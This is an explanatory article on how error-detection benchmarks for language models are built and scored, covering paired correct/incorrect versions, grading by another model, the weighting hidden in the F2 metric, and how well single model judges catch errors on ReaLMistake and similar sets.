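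Ren and colleagues did not run their detectors on injected errors, so their results do not measure how much the source of the errors affects detection. *FindTheFlaws* contains both natural and injected errors, but in different subjects. The best F1 was 93.7% on medical solutions with natural errors, 79.9% on science solutions with errors written by experts, and 87.2% on mathematics solutions with errors inserted by a model. Natural errors were not harder to detect here, but the subjects and the proportions of flawed solutions differ too much to isolate the effect of the errors' source. A direct test would need natural and injected errors in responses to the same questions.

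### Correct twins

Another advantage of injection is that the original response remains available as a correct version of the altered one. In Delulu, a judge sees the correct and the wrong version of the same program in separate sessions, so it cannot compare them and pick the better one. It gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the correct version and rejects the wrong one. A judge that flags every program gets an F1 of 66.7% on such a balanced set but a paired score of zero, and random guessing gives a paired score of 25%.

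The following table lists the results of the eight judges that Erfanian and colleagues tested:

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 20.9% | 77.4% | 74.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.3% | 13.1% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84.9% | 10.6% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 74.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.6% | 5.9% | 93.4% | 88.2% | 77.9% |
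| GPT-5.4 | 86.5% | 3.8% | 95.8% | 90.9% | 82.8% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 87.0% | 1.2% | 98.6% | 92.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 91.2% | 3.1% | 96.7% | 93.9% | 88.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 93.8% | 1.8% | 98.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% |

F1 and the paired score rank the judges in the same order, but the paired score ranges over 40 points, compared with about 22 for F1. Recall ranges from 0.716 to 0.938, and every judge missed wrong completions more often than it rejected correct ones.

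In the paired results, GPT-4o-mini was right about both versions in 52.3% of pairs. Its separate rates imply that it accepted both versions in 26.8% of pairs and rejected both in 19.3%. In nearly half the pairs, changing the one element that decides whether the program runs did not change its verdict. Claude 4.5 Opus gave both versions the same verdict in about 8% of pairs.

False imports were the hardest errors for five of the eight judges in Erfanian and colleagues' results, although they write that this was true of every judge. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini did worse on parameters, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did worse on methods. Undefined variables were the easiest for all eight, presumably because a judge can find them by reading the program, whereas spotting a false import requires knowing which packages exist.

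Small differences between the top judges are hard to interpret because of how Erfanian and colleagues selected the pairs. Four judges, including GPT-5.2-Codex, reviewed the candidate pairs before the final test. A pair stayed in if at least one of them accepted the wrong version or at least two rejected the correct one. Some pairs are therefore in the benchmark because GPT-5.2-Codex got them wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus had no part in the selection, which may partly explain its 3.9-point lead. A Claude model wrote the errors, which could also have helped or hindered the Claude judges.

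### Grading free-text findings

Step numbers and yes/no verdicts are easy to score automatically, but descriptions and quoted passages are harder because two people rarely word the same finding identically. Researchers often use another language model to decide whether a detector's finding matches the known error, and this grader can also make mistakes.

For FINAL, GPT-4o receives the summary and matches the detector's list of errors to the annotators' list. As a check, human annotators did the same matching on 140 summaries for every tested model and prompt. Against their matches, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92. At those rates, it counts about 3% too few matches, so a reported recall of 0.67 would correspond to a true value of about 0.69. GPT-4o was also one of the tested detectors, which could have biased the grading in its favour, but it scored well below Claude 3.5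 Sonnet.

*FLAWS* uses two methods to check whether a detector's excerpt matches the inserted error, and gives credit if either finds a match. The first counts the word changes needed to turn the excerpt into the known faulty text, and accepts the excerpt if the two are more than half alike. The second prompts the model that inserted the error to judge whether the excerpt corresponds to it. Two human annotators judged 285 detection attempts and agreed on 253. The automatic result matched theirs in 246 of those 253 cases, wrongly gave credit in six and wrongly withheld it in one.

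The automatic method slightly overcounted successes, finding 68 where the annotators found 63. If it overcounted at the same rate across the whole benchmark, GPT 5's 39.1% would be closer to 36%. The check covers only the clearer cases, because it leaves out the 32 attempts on which the annotators disagreed.

Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to compare error descriptions, and they acknowledge that the model may favour certain styles of explanation. In all three benchmarks, a detector's score depends partly on another model's judgment, so a difference of a few points between two detectors could be due to the grading model.

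The table below compares the main designs. The best results come from the original papers, and newer models may do better.

| Benchmark | Errors | Size | Labels | Main metric | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake (2023) | Natural, in puzzles | 2,186 solutions | Annotators; software for brackets | Correct first wrong step, or correctly none | GPT-4, 52.9% |
| ProcessBench (2024) | Natural, in mathematics | 3,400 solutions | Three agreeing experts | Harmonic mean of accuracy on erroneous and correct solutions | o1-mini |
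| FINAL (2025) | Natural, in summaries | 1,405 summaries | Researchers, with suggestions from a model | F1 for individual errors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.67 |
| FLAWS (2025) | Injected, in scientific papers | 713 cases | Known from insertion; sample checked by people | Error found within ten excerpts | GPT 5, 39.1% |
| AuthenHallu (2025) | Natural, in real conversations | 800 responses | Three annotators, then one | F1 for yes/no verdicts | Qwen-3-32B, 63.9%; 64.3% with context |
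| Delulu (2026) | Injected, in code | 1,951 pairs | Running the code, then expert review | Both versions judged correctly | Claude 4.5 Opus, 92.1% |

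## Why use F2, and what does it weigh?

Most benchmarks for error detection report F1. Chen and colleagues, who compare ways for models to debate whether a response is wrong, focus on F2 because it gives recall more weight than precision. This choice can change which detector scores higher. It also determines how many false alarms count as much as one missed error, and that number depends on how well the detector performs.

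### The formula and its origin

F2 belongs to a family of scores. With P for precision, R for recall and β for a positive number that the researcher chooses,

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

Setting β = 1 gives F1, and setting β = 2 gives F2 = 5PR/(4P + R). As β grows, the score approaches recall. The detector that flags 74 of 87 erroneous responses and 15 of 53 correct ones has an F1 of 84.1% and an F2 of 84.7%.

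*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the formula to van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*. Van Rijsbergen wanted one number for how well a system retrieves the documents relevant to a query. He called his measure E, and Fβ is 1 − E. The letter F dates from a 1992 evaluation of systems that extract information from text, and was apparently taken by mistake from a different function in his book.

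Van Rijsbergen described the score as suited to a user who attaches β times as much importance to recall as to precision. This sounds like a weight of two to one for F2, but his definition concerns the point at which the user would trade a little precision for an equal amount of recall. Differentiating the formula shows that a small gain in recall raises Fβ by β²P²/R² times as much as an equal gain in precision. The two gains are worth the same when R = βP. (The book prints this condition upside down, as P/R = β, but its formula gives R/P = β.)

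For F2, "twice as important" therefore means that an extra point of recall raises the score more than an extra point of precision until recall is twice precision, for example 80% recall and 40% precision. When the two are equal, a point of recall raises F2 four times as much as a point of precision. At 100% recall and 62% precision, it raises F2 about one and a half times as much.

The argument for this kind of average rests on diminishing returns. Van Rijsbergen assumed that a user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but not make the same trade again. Christen and colleagues consider the choice of the harmonic mean arbitrary because other averages, such as the geometric mean, also fit this assumption.

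### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

The exchange rate is easier to see in counts. Let TP be the number of errors that the detector catches, FN the number it misses and FP the number of false alarms. Then

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP).

The 4 suggests that a miss always costs as much as four false alarms, but that is true only of a perfect detector. A benchmark contains a fixed number of erroneous responses, N = TP + FN, so the denominator equals 4N + TP + FP. The last two terms add up to the number of flagged responses, which gives

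F2 = 5TP / (4N + number flagged).

*Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) gives the same expression for any β, in proportions instead of counts.

Call the denominator D. If the detector misses an error that it previously caught, the numerator falls by 5 and D falls by 1, so F2 drops by about (5 − F2)/D. If it raises one more false alarm, the numerator stays the same and D rises by 1, so F2 drops by about F2/D. Dividing the first drop by the second shows that one miss costs as much as

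(5 − F2) / F2

extra false alarms. That is 4 when F2 is 1, 4.8 when it is 0.86 and 9 when it is 0.5.

The detector with 74 caught errors and 15 false alarms has an F2 of 84.7%. At that score, one more missed error lowers F2 as much as about 4.9 more false alarms. If the detector had missed one of the 74 errors it caught, its F2 would have been 83.7%, and five more false alarms would have had the same effect.

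F2 therefore penalizes a miss more heavily, relative to a false alarm, when the detector is worse. The harm to a user who receives a wrong answer does not depend on how many other errors the detector caught, so it does not justify this change in weight. F2 treats a miss as exactly four times as bad as a false alarm only at a perfect score.

The number of false alarms that one miss is worth also differs between tasks. DeepSeek-R1, one of the single judges that Chen and colleagues tested, had an F2 of 84.7% on ReaLMistake's mathematics problems, where a miss was worth 4.9 false alarms, and 57.0% on its answerability task, where a miss was worth 7.8. An average over tasks therefore combines scores that weigh misses differently against false alarms. Christen and colleagues report a related objection, that averaging F-scores makes little sense because, unlike precision and recall, they are not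 proportions.

### A change of ranking

The choice of β can determine which of two detectors scores higher, as an invented example shows. Both detectors judge the same 140 responses, 87 of which contain an error.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 87) | 70 | 84 |
| False alarms (of 53) | 5 | 35 |
| Precision | 93.3% | 70.6% |
| Recall | 80.5% | 96.6% |
| F1 | 86.4% | 81.6% |
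| F2 | 82.7% | 89.9% |

Detector B catches 14 more errors than A and raises 30 more false alarms, or about 2.1 for each additional error caught. At these scores, a miss counts as much as about 1.4 false alarms in F1 and nearly 5 in F2, so A scores higher on F1 and B scores higher on F2. A team that knows how many false alarms are as bad as one miss can choose without either score. B is better if that number is above 2.1, and A is better if it is below.

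F2 can also rank detectors differently from a penalty of one point per false alarm and four per miss. Suppose a third detector, C, catches 80 of the errors and raises 50 false alarms. C's penalty is 78 points and A's is 73, yet C has the higher F2, at 83.7%.

Christen and colleagues show that an F-score equals a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall, with weights that depend on those two values. In F2, the weight on recall is 4P/(4P + R), which is 82% for A and 75% for B, so the two detectors in the table are scored with different weights.

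Such reversals also occur in published comparisons. In Collot and colleagues' study, one judge finds 63 of the 83 policy violations and raises 133 false alarms, while another finds 47 and raises 69 false alarms. The second judge has the higher F1 (47% against 45%), but the first has the higher F2 (60% against 52%) when calculated from the study's counts.

### When should a detector flag a response?

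Suppose that a detector knows the true probability p that a response contains an error. Flagging the response adds 5p to the expected numerator of F2 and 1 to the denominator. A fraction increases when the ratio of the two additions is greater than its current value, so flagging raises F2 if 5p is greater than F2. Over a large set of responses, the best rule is therefore to flag a response when

p > F2* / 5,

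where F2* is the best attainable F2 on that set. If F2* is 0.86, close to the best average in Chen and colleagues' comparison, the threshold is about 17%.

*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that no rule achieves a higher Fβ than applying the best threshold to the true probability, and *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) shows that this threshold is unique. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) show in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the best threshold for F1 is half the highest attainable F1, and note that their results extend to other values of β.

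The threshold and the exchange rate express the same trade-off:

| Best attainable F2 | False alarms worth one miss | Flag when the probability of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.0 | 20.0% |
| 0.86 | 4.8 | 17.2% |
| 0.70 | 6.1 | 14.0% |
| 0.50 | 9.0 | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.0 | 5.0% |

Because F2 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 20%. A detector tuned for F2 therefore flags many responses that are probably correct, and it should flag responses more readily the worse it is at telling wrong ones from correct ones. Lipton and colleagues prove for F1 that a classifier with no information does best by flagging everything, and the same holds for F2.

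Lipton and colleagues also describe what can happen with software that assigns subject labels to medical articles. If the software loses the information it needs to recognise a rare subject, the threshold that maximises the average F1 over labels falls so low that the software assigns that label often, which they consider far from desirable.

If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, a response is worth flagging when the probability p that it contains an error is greater than 1/(1 + c). Unlike the threshold that maximizes F2, this threshold doesn't depend on the other responses or on how good the detector is.

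For example, suppose that checking each flagged response takes six minutes and repairing a missed error takes an hour. A missed error then takes 54 minutes more than a caught one, while a false alarm wastes six. The ratio is nine to one, so the team should flag any response with more than a 10% chance of an error. Maximising F2 gives the same threshold only if the best attainable score, F2*, is 0.50. With a better detector, whose F2* is 0.86, the F2 threshold rises to 17%, and the detector passes responses with a 10% to 17% chance of an error, even though they are worth checking.

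The F2 threshold also makes the verdict on a response depend on the other responses in the set. Lipton and colleagues call the equivalent property of F1 the "batch observation". The detector should pass a response with a 15% chance of an error in a set where F2* is 0.86, but flag the same response in a set where F2* is 0.50.

Both rules require reliable probabilities, which language models do not always provide. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models detect fabricated or inaccurate references in scientific papers. The average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a 17% threshold would be of little use with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

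Many detectors give only a yes/no verdict, so the wording of the prompt helps set their threshold for flagging an error. When Kim and colleagues gave four models four versions of a prompt, the wording changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points but barely changed the ranking of the models. A low F2 may therefore reflect a prompt that makes a model too reluctant to flag errors, and a different prompt could raise the score without the model getting better at telling correct responses from erroneous ones.

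### When is a miss the worse mistake?

Recall deserves more weight when flagged responses get a second check that can clear a false alarm in minutes, while passed responses go to users without further review. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies model judges of agents that carry out transactions, argues that research on such judges usually measures their agreement with human preferences, which does not show what they miss.

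The same paper argues that developers should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the quality figures they report. To estimate the true error rate, the standard correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of responses flagged, then divides the result by recall minus the false-alarm rate. If a judge catches one error in five, raises no false alarms and flags 3% of responses, the estimate is 15%. This corrects the overall figure but does not show which responses contain the missed errors. Low recall therefore matters less in a judge that only monitors average quality than in one that decides which responses reach users.

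Another argument for favouring recall is that finding an item the tool missed can take people longer than dismissing a false alarm. Berry (2021), in slides on evaluating tools for software requirements, recommends choosing β to suit the task and bases a default value on the share of candidates that are relevant. If one candidate in twenty is relevant, a person has to read about twenty to find one that the tool missed, but only one to dismiss a false alarm. This argument only weakly supports favouring recall on ReaLMistake, where 62% of GPT-4's responses contain an error and a reader finds one in every 1.6 responses. A case for F2 there has to be based on the harm that missed errors would cause in use.

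*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of software requirements, instead treats precision and F1 as the primary metrics, on the grounds that they penalise both false alarms and misses. F1 does penalise both, but precision does not count misses.

False alarms matter more when review time is scarce or a flag blocks good work. In a tool that checks code as a developer writes it, repeated false alarms interrupt the work and may lead the developer to ignore the tool, so Erfanian and colleagues consider high precision the important practical property. Their judges missed errors more often than they raised false alarms, but the frequency of each mistake does not show which does more harm.

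Conferences that screen papers for fabricated references face both problems. A person has to check every flag, and Kim and colleagues describe a flag as an accusation against a named author. Their results show that F2 can favour a model that wrongly flags most valid references. GPT-5.4 caught 76.7% of the faulty references and flagged 22.8% of the valid ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% and flagged 70.2%. GPT-5.4 had the higher F1 (78.3% against 72.7%), but DeepSeek-V3.2 had the higher F2, at about 83% against 77% when calculated from the published rates.

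About 54% of the references in that test were faulty, but Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for a conference. At 2%, 20 of 1,000 references would be faulty. If the models' detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would catch about 15 of them and raise 223 false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3.2 would catch about 18 and raise 688. Each additional error caught would come with more than 150 additional false alarms. F2 would be about 24% for GPT-5.4 and 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the ranking would reverse again.

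Kim and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate largely determines whether a conference can use a detector. They say ranking detectors by recall could still make sense, depending on how common errors are, how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and how much reviewing people can do.

High recall is sometimes possible with far fewer false alarms. When GPT-5.1 could look references up in several databases, it caught 96.7% of the faulty ones but also flagged 47.8% of the valid ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. Kim and colleagues then had a rule-based tool check the references first and pass only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1, which caught 97.4% of the faulty references and flagged 3.9% of the valid ones. This result is probably optimistic, since they developed the tool alongside the benchmark. By the same calculation, F2 rises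 only from about 90% to 97%, even though false alarms fall by more than 90%.

Researchers in grammatical error correction commonly use F0.5, which favours precision, because a wrong correction can mislead a learner or spoil a good sentence, while a missed mistake leaves the text as it was. The formula is F0.5 = 5TP/(5TP + FN + 4FP), where the 4 multiplies false alarms instead of misses, as it does in F2. The relative weight of the two errors still depends on the score, and one miss lowers it as much as (1.25 − F0.5)/F0.5 false alarms. At a perfect score, that is a quarter of a false alarm. Below 62.5%, a miss lowers even F0.5 more than a false alarm does.

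### Who uses F2 for model errors?

Chen and colleagues justify F2 by saying that it emphasises finding all the errors, which they call critical to error detection. They do not estimate how much harm a missed error does or explain why β should be 2. They also report F1, following earlier work on ReaLMistake.

F2 appears to be rare in research on detecting language models' errors. Kamoi et al., Ren et al. and Peisakhovsky et al. all use F1.

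Researchers can report recall separately to draw attention to missed errors without choosing a value of β. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, reports precision, recall and F1 for the passages that judges mark as wrong, then breaks recall down by type of error. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall recall, at 0.48. The strongest judges found only 19% to 31% of the errors in the "Cultural Missingness" category.

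Using F2 instead of F1 changes the ranking of the single judges in Chen and colleagues' results. On GPT-4's responses, DeepSeek-R1 has the highest average F1 of the five models tested alone, at 75.4%, narrowly ahead of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. But its average F2 is 74.1%, well below GPT-4o-mini's 82.2% and Llama 3.1 70B's 81.7%.

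## How well does a single model detect errors?

In early 2024, the most capable language models missed most of the errors in GPT-4's responses. Kamoi and colleagues tested seven open models and five closed ones, including Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4, as single judges on ReaLMistake. Each judge read the task and the response, explained its view, and ended with a prescribed sentence saying whether the response contained an error. The researchers wrote four versions of the prompt, used the same four for every task, and averaged the results.

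The table gives the precision and recall of six of the judges and the human experts on responses from GPT-4-0613. The experts judged 35 responses per task. GPT-4-0125 is a version of GPT-4 from January 2024.

| Judge | Problem generation: precision / recall | Fact verification: precision / recall | Answerability: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | 88.9% / 59.5% | 95.0% / 11.9% | 88.2% / 12.6% |
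| GPT-4-0613 | 94.4% / 48.0% | 100.0% / 6.8% | 79.9% / 11.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.9% / 35.9% | 78.2% / 38.6% | 74.9% / 26.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 82.9% / 23.3% | 67.1% / 17.0% | 55.4% / 8.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.0% / 75.3% | 62.4% / 83.2% | 65.2% / 79.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.6% / 52.3% | 62.0% / 73.0% | 62.2% / 81.3% |
| Human experts | 100.0% / 81.8% | 95.5% / 95.5% | 95.0% / 86.4% |

Stronger models generally had higher precision but lower recall. Kamoi and colleagues measured strength by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation between rating and precision was 0.90 on problem generation, 0.78 on fact verification and 0.58 on answerability. The correlation between rating and recall was −0.77 on fact verification and −0.75 on answerability, but almost zero on problem generation, where the lowest-rated model, Mistral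 7B, caught only 4.3% of the errors.

On fact verification, GPT-4-0125 has an F2 of about 14% and Llama 2 70B has one of about 78%, calculated from their precision and recall. But Llama's precision of 62.4% is almost the same as the share of all responses that contain errors, 62.9%, so a response it flagged was no more likely to contain an error than one picked at random. Llama's published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 84% of the correct responses, while GPT-4-0125 flagged only about 1%.

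Kamoi and colleagues report that many judges had a lower F1 than a baseline that flags responses at random, at the base rate of errors. Such judges can still give informative verdicts. On fact verification, GPT-4-0125 had an F1 of 20.8%, compared with 62.9% for the baseline, because it flagged so few responses, but 95% of its flags were correct.

### Prompts and repeated samples

The four prompts combined two wordings with two orders of the possible verdicts. One wording asked the judge to detect errors, and the other asked it to evaluate whether the response was valid. Both gave the same definition of an error. Asking for errors raised recall by 16.9 points on average. Changing the order of the verdicts changed recall by an average of 16.0 points when the prompt asked for errors and 27.2 points when it asked about validity. The effects varied widely between judges, with standard deviations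 of 20 to 24 points, so some judges hardly changed or moved the other way.

In the paper's main text, Kamoi and colleagues report that listing "error" before "no error" in the prompt raised recall, but in an appendix figure caption they report that the opposite order did. The paper's other results fit the main text better. They include separate results for three judges with one prompt that lists "error" first, and all three had higher recall with it than their average over the four prompts. However, that prompt also asks the judge to detect errors, so its wording may explain part of the difference.

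For weaker judges, the choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. With one prompt, Mixtral 8x7B caught 90.3% of the errors in a sample of 50 fact verifications, but it averaged 44.3% over all four prompts on the full set. The strongest judges varied much less, and rewording the prompt did little to raise their low recall. GPT-4-0125, for example, caught 12.9% of the errors in the same sample and averaged 11.9% over all four prompts on the full set.

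Self-consistency, which samples one model several times and takes the most frequent verdict, did not reliably help either. Kamoi and colleagues drew five verdicts per response from GPT-4-0125, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, on 50 responses from each task. Compared with a single verdict, F1 rose in five of the nine model-task combinations and fell in four. The largest gain was for GPT-4-0125 on problem generation, from 74.5% to 83.0%. Judging by its recall, GPT-4-0125 caught three more of the 29 errors on that task, one more of the 31 on fact verification, and one fewer of the 28 on answerability.

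Self-consistency takes a majority vote among a model's samples, which reinforces the verdict the model already tends to give. If each sample independently has a 30% chance of flagging a particular erroneous response, a majority of five flags it only 16% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the majority flags it 68% of the time. Self-consistency can therefore make a judge more likely to miss the errors it already usually misses.

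The third attempted improvement was to give the judge a short list of steps for reading the input and the response, checking every requirement, and explaining each check. F1 rose in 27 of the 72 combinations of twelve models and six sets of responses. The effect varied even for a single model. Claude 3 Opus gained 19.5 points of recall on GPT-4's mathematics problems but lost 31.8 on GPT-4's fact verifications.

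### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge's explanation matters when another model uses it to correct the response. Kamoi and colleagues read the explanations of five judges, 20 from each task. The explanations from GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus were relatively good but contained mistakes, especially on problem generation.

In the Marla example, GPT-4 had to write a problem about relative speed and round a number in the solution, and did neither. Claude 3 Opus accepted the response. It claimed that the problem involved relative speed and that the answer of 32 kilometres satisfied the rounding requirement, although 32 was the exact result. Llama 2 70B rightly flagged the response, but because of its own arithmetic error. It multiplied 12.8 kilometres per hour by 2.5 hours and got 3,200 metres. A model that followed this critique would replace a correct calculation with a wrong one and leave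 the real faults in place.

Stronger judges also gave partly wrong explanations. In the Adams example, GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus both correctly judged that GPT-4 should have concluded that the claim was "not supported". But both also accepted GPT-4's false statement that the evidence gave Adams's birthplace. Although their verdicts were right, a revision based on their explanations would probably keep that statement.

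Chen and colleagues measured how often newer judges name the errors that human annotators noted, using GPT-4's mathematics problems:

| Kind of error | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong types of number | 17.6% | 38.2% |
| Required phrase | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable problem | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Missing required content | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Calculation error | 0.0% | 50.0% |

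The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 34, 12, 10, 7 and 2 errors. If these are the actual counts, Llama 3.1 70B named 16 of the 65 errors and DeepSeek-R1 named 26. The last two rows cover too few cases to be very informative.

Llama 3.1 70B still had the higher F2 on this task, at 90.0% against DeepSeek-R1's 84.7%. The published F1 and F2 imply that Llama flagged 130 of the 140 responses and caught 86 of the 87 erroneous ones. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 89 and caught 74. Llama's recall was nearly perfect, but its explanations usually missed the fault a person had found. Such a judge can select responses for human review, but its explanations would not help the reviewer much.

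### Newer judges

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report the following F2 scores for single judges on GPT-4's responses:

| Judge | Problem generation | Fact verification | Answerability | Average F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.1% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 70.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 80.6% | 57.0% | 74.1% |
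| Mistral-Small-2603 | 78.1% | 50.0% | 37.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.7% | 28.8% | 33.0% | 46.5% |
| Human experts | 84.9% | 95.5% | 88.0% | 89.4% |

(Their table prints the experts' average F2 as 91.98%, which is in fact the average of the experts' F1 scores. The two averages appear to have changed places.)

Some newer models still had the low recall seen in 2024. On fact verification, Qwen 2.5 72B caught only about a quarter of the errors, judging by its scores. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did much better on that task, but its implied recall on answerability was only 54%. All five judges did best on problem generation, where they could check a response against requirements listed in the input.

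These scores need careful interpretation because some models get a high F2 in large part by flagging responses often. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B have a higher F2 on problem generation than the human experts, who raised no false alarms. The 2024 rates for Llama 2 70B give it an average F2 of about 76%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's, although its flags were little better than chance on two of the three tasks.

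The scores also depend on the sampling temperature. Those in the table come from runs at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic. Chen and colleagues also ran three of the judges ten times each at temperature 1, which allows more variation. The average F2 was then 81.0% for GPT-4o-mini, 77.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 62.4% for Mistral-Small-2603. Llama's score was 4.4 points lower than at temperature 0, and Mistral's was 7.3 points higher. The half-point gap between the top two judges in the table is therefore too small to rank them.

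Chen and colleagues tested self-consistency, which combines several samples from each judge, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Adding samples soon stopped helping, and F2 then rose and fell without a trend.

On Llama 2 70B's responses, the average F2 was 89.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 90.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Chen and colleagues conclude that a weak model's errors are easier to detect. That is plausible, but those responses also have a higher base rate of errors, which raises F2.

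There seem to be no published ReaLMistake results for a frontier model released in 2026. The newest judge in the comparison appears from its name to be Mistral-Small-2603, a small model. The benchmark therefore does not show whether current frontier models still miss as many natural errors as those of 2024 did.

Results on other tasks suggest that recent models can detect errors well when the error is definite and the relevant information is available. The best recent models detected altered code well in Delulu, but recent models were less reliable on faulty references and missed more than half of the cultural errors in JuICE. Much of the newer testing uses planted errors. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), for example, plants made-up facts and reversed logical relations in answers on medicine, law, mathematics and other subjects.

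How a judge compares with others also depends on the kind of error. In *FLAWS*, GPT 5 and DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 were nearly tied at finding errors in the assumptions of scientific papers (estimated abilities of 1.68 and 1.67), but GPT 5 was clearly ahead on errors in algorithms and proofs (2.17 against 1.42).

### The tendency to accept

Judges miss errors partly because they tend to accept whatever they read, which Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. In their study of feedback on pupils' Python programs, the same fourteen models wrote and judged the feedback. People labelled nearly 6,000 items of feedback from six of the models. An item was invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that was not in the pupil's program.

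Most judges tested by Jain and colleagues had a recall below 25% and a false-alarm rate below 4%, with errors as the positive class. Jain and colleagues treat valid responses as the positive class, so they report these results as true-negative rates below 25% and true-positive rates above 96%.

The labelled set contains 453 invalid and 5,520 valid items. A judge with 25% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate would catch 113 invalid items, miss 340 and wrongly reject 221 valid ones. About two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes, even though it would rarely reject anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge least likely to accept an item, would catch 242 invalid items and wrongly reject 894 valid ones at its published rates.

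Such figures could mean that a judge's threshold for flagging errors is too high, or that it cannot detect the errors. Lowering the threshold would help only in the first case. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that both the threshold and the ability to detect errors matter. It rejected valid items more often than the other judges, which indicates a lower threshold. But the gap between its recall and false-alarm rate was also larger, at 37 points compared with 21 for the judge in the example, which suggests that it was also better at distinguishing errors from valid items.

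These fourteen judges generally overestimated how often a model's feedback was valid, but the largest single error was an underestimate. One judge estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback was valid, compared with 92.8% according to the human labels. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs lacked a usable verdict, which makes the estimates less reliable. Jain and colleagues' main remedy for overestimation within a panel is to let a few dissenting judges overrule the rest.

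The same model can accept too much on one task and too little on another. GPT-4o-mini was among the fourteen judges, yet its F1 and F2 on ReaLMistake's mathematics problems imply that it flagged 129 of 140 responses, including 44 of the 53 correct ones. It probably flagged so many because the ReaLMistake prompt tells the judge to flag any breach of a long list of requirements. Agreeableness therefore depends on the task and prompt as well as the model, so developers have to measure it for each new use.

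It is also unclear whether stronger models are more lenient or stricter judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models score responses to questions about Korean culture from 1 to 5. The smaller models tended to score poor responses too high, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models tended to give few high scores. On ReaLMistake, by contrast, it was the stronger models of 2024 that accepted too many faulty responses. In the Korean study, judges also failed to penalise responses into which people had inserted false information or misrepresentations of Korean culture.

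### Errors that a model repeats

A judge may also miss an error because it shares the mistaken belief that produced it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a related case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0, then drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others had the same meaning.

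One study tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. It counted self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats when sampled again. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

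Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on responses from four models. For each detector they compared the ROC area, which measures how well its scores separate correct answers from wrong ones:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model gave its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
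| Variation in meaning among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The third detector treats variation as a sign of error, so it almost inevitably misses errors that never vary. It gives them the same score as the most confident correct answers, and its ROC area is close to or below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The ROC area of the second detector, which most resembles a single judge, fell by 0.09 to 0.15. This suggests that a model often fails to detect a mistake it makes every time.

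A second model may not make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The second model might still fail to detect the first one's error, since it might not give a consistent answer of its own.

ReaLMistake's recall figures fit the idea of shared blind spots. They can be compared for judges reading GPT-4-0613's responses and Llama 2 70B's:

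| Judge | Fact verification: GPT-4's errors | Fact verification: Llama 2's errors | Answerability: GPT-4's errors | Answerability: Llama 2's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
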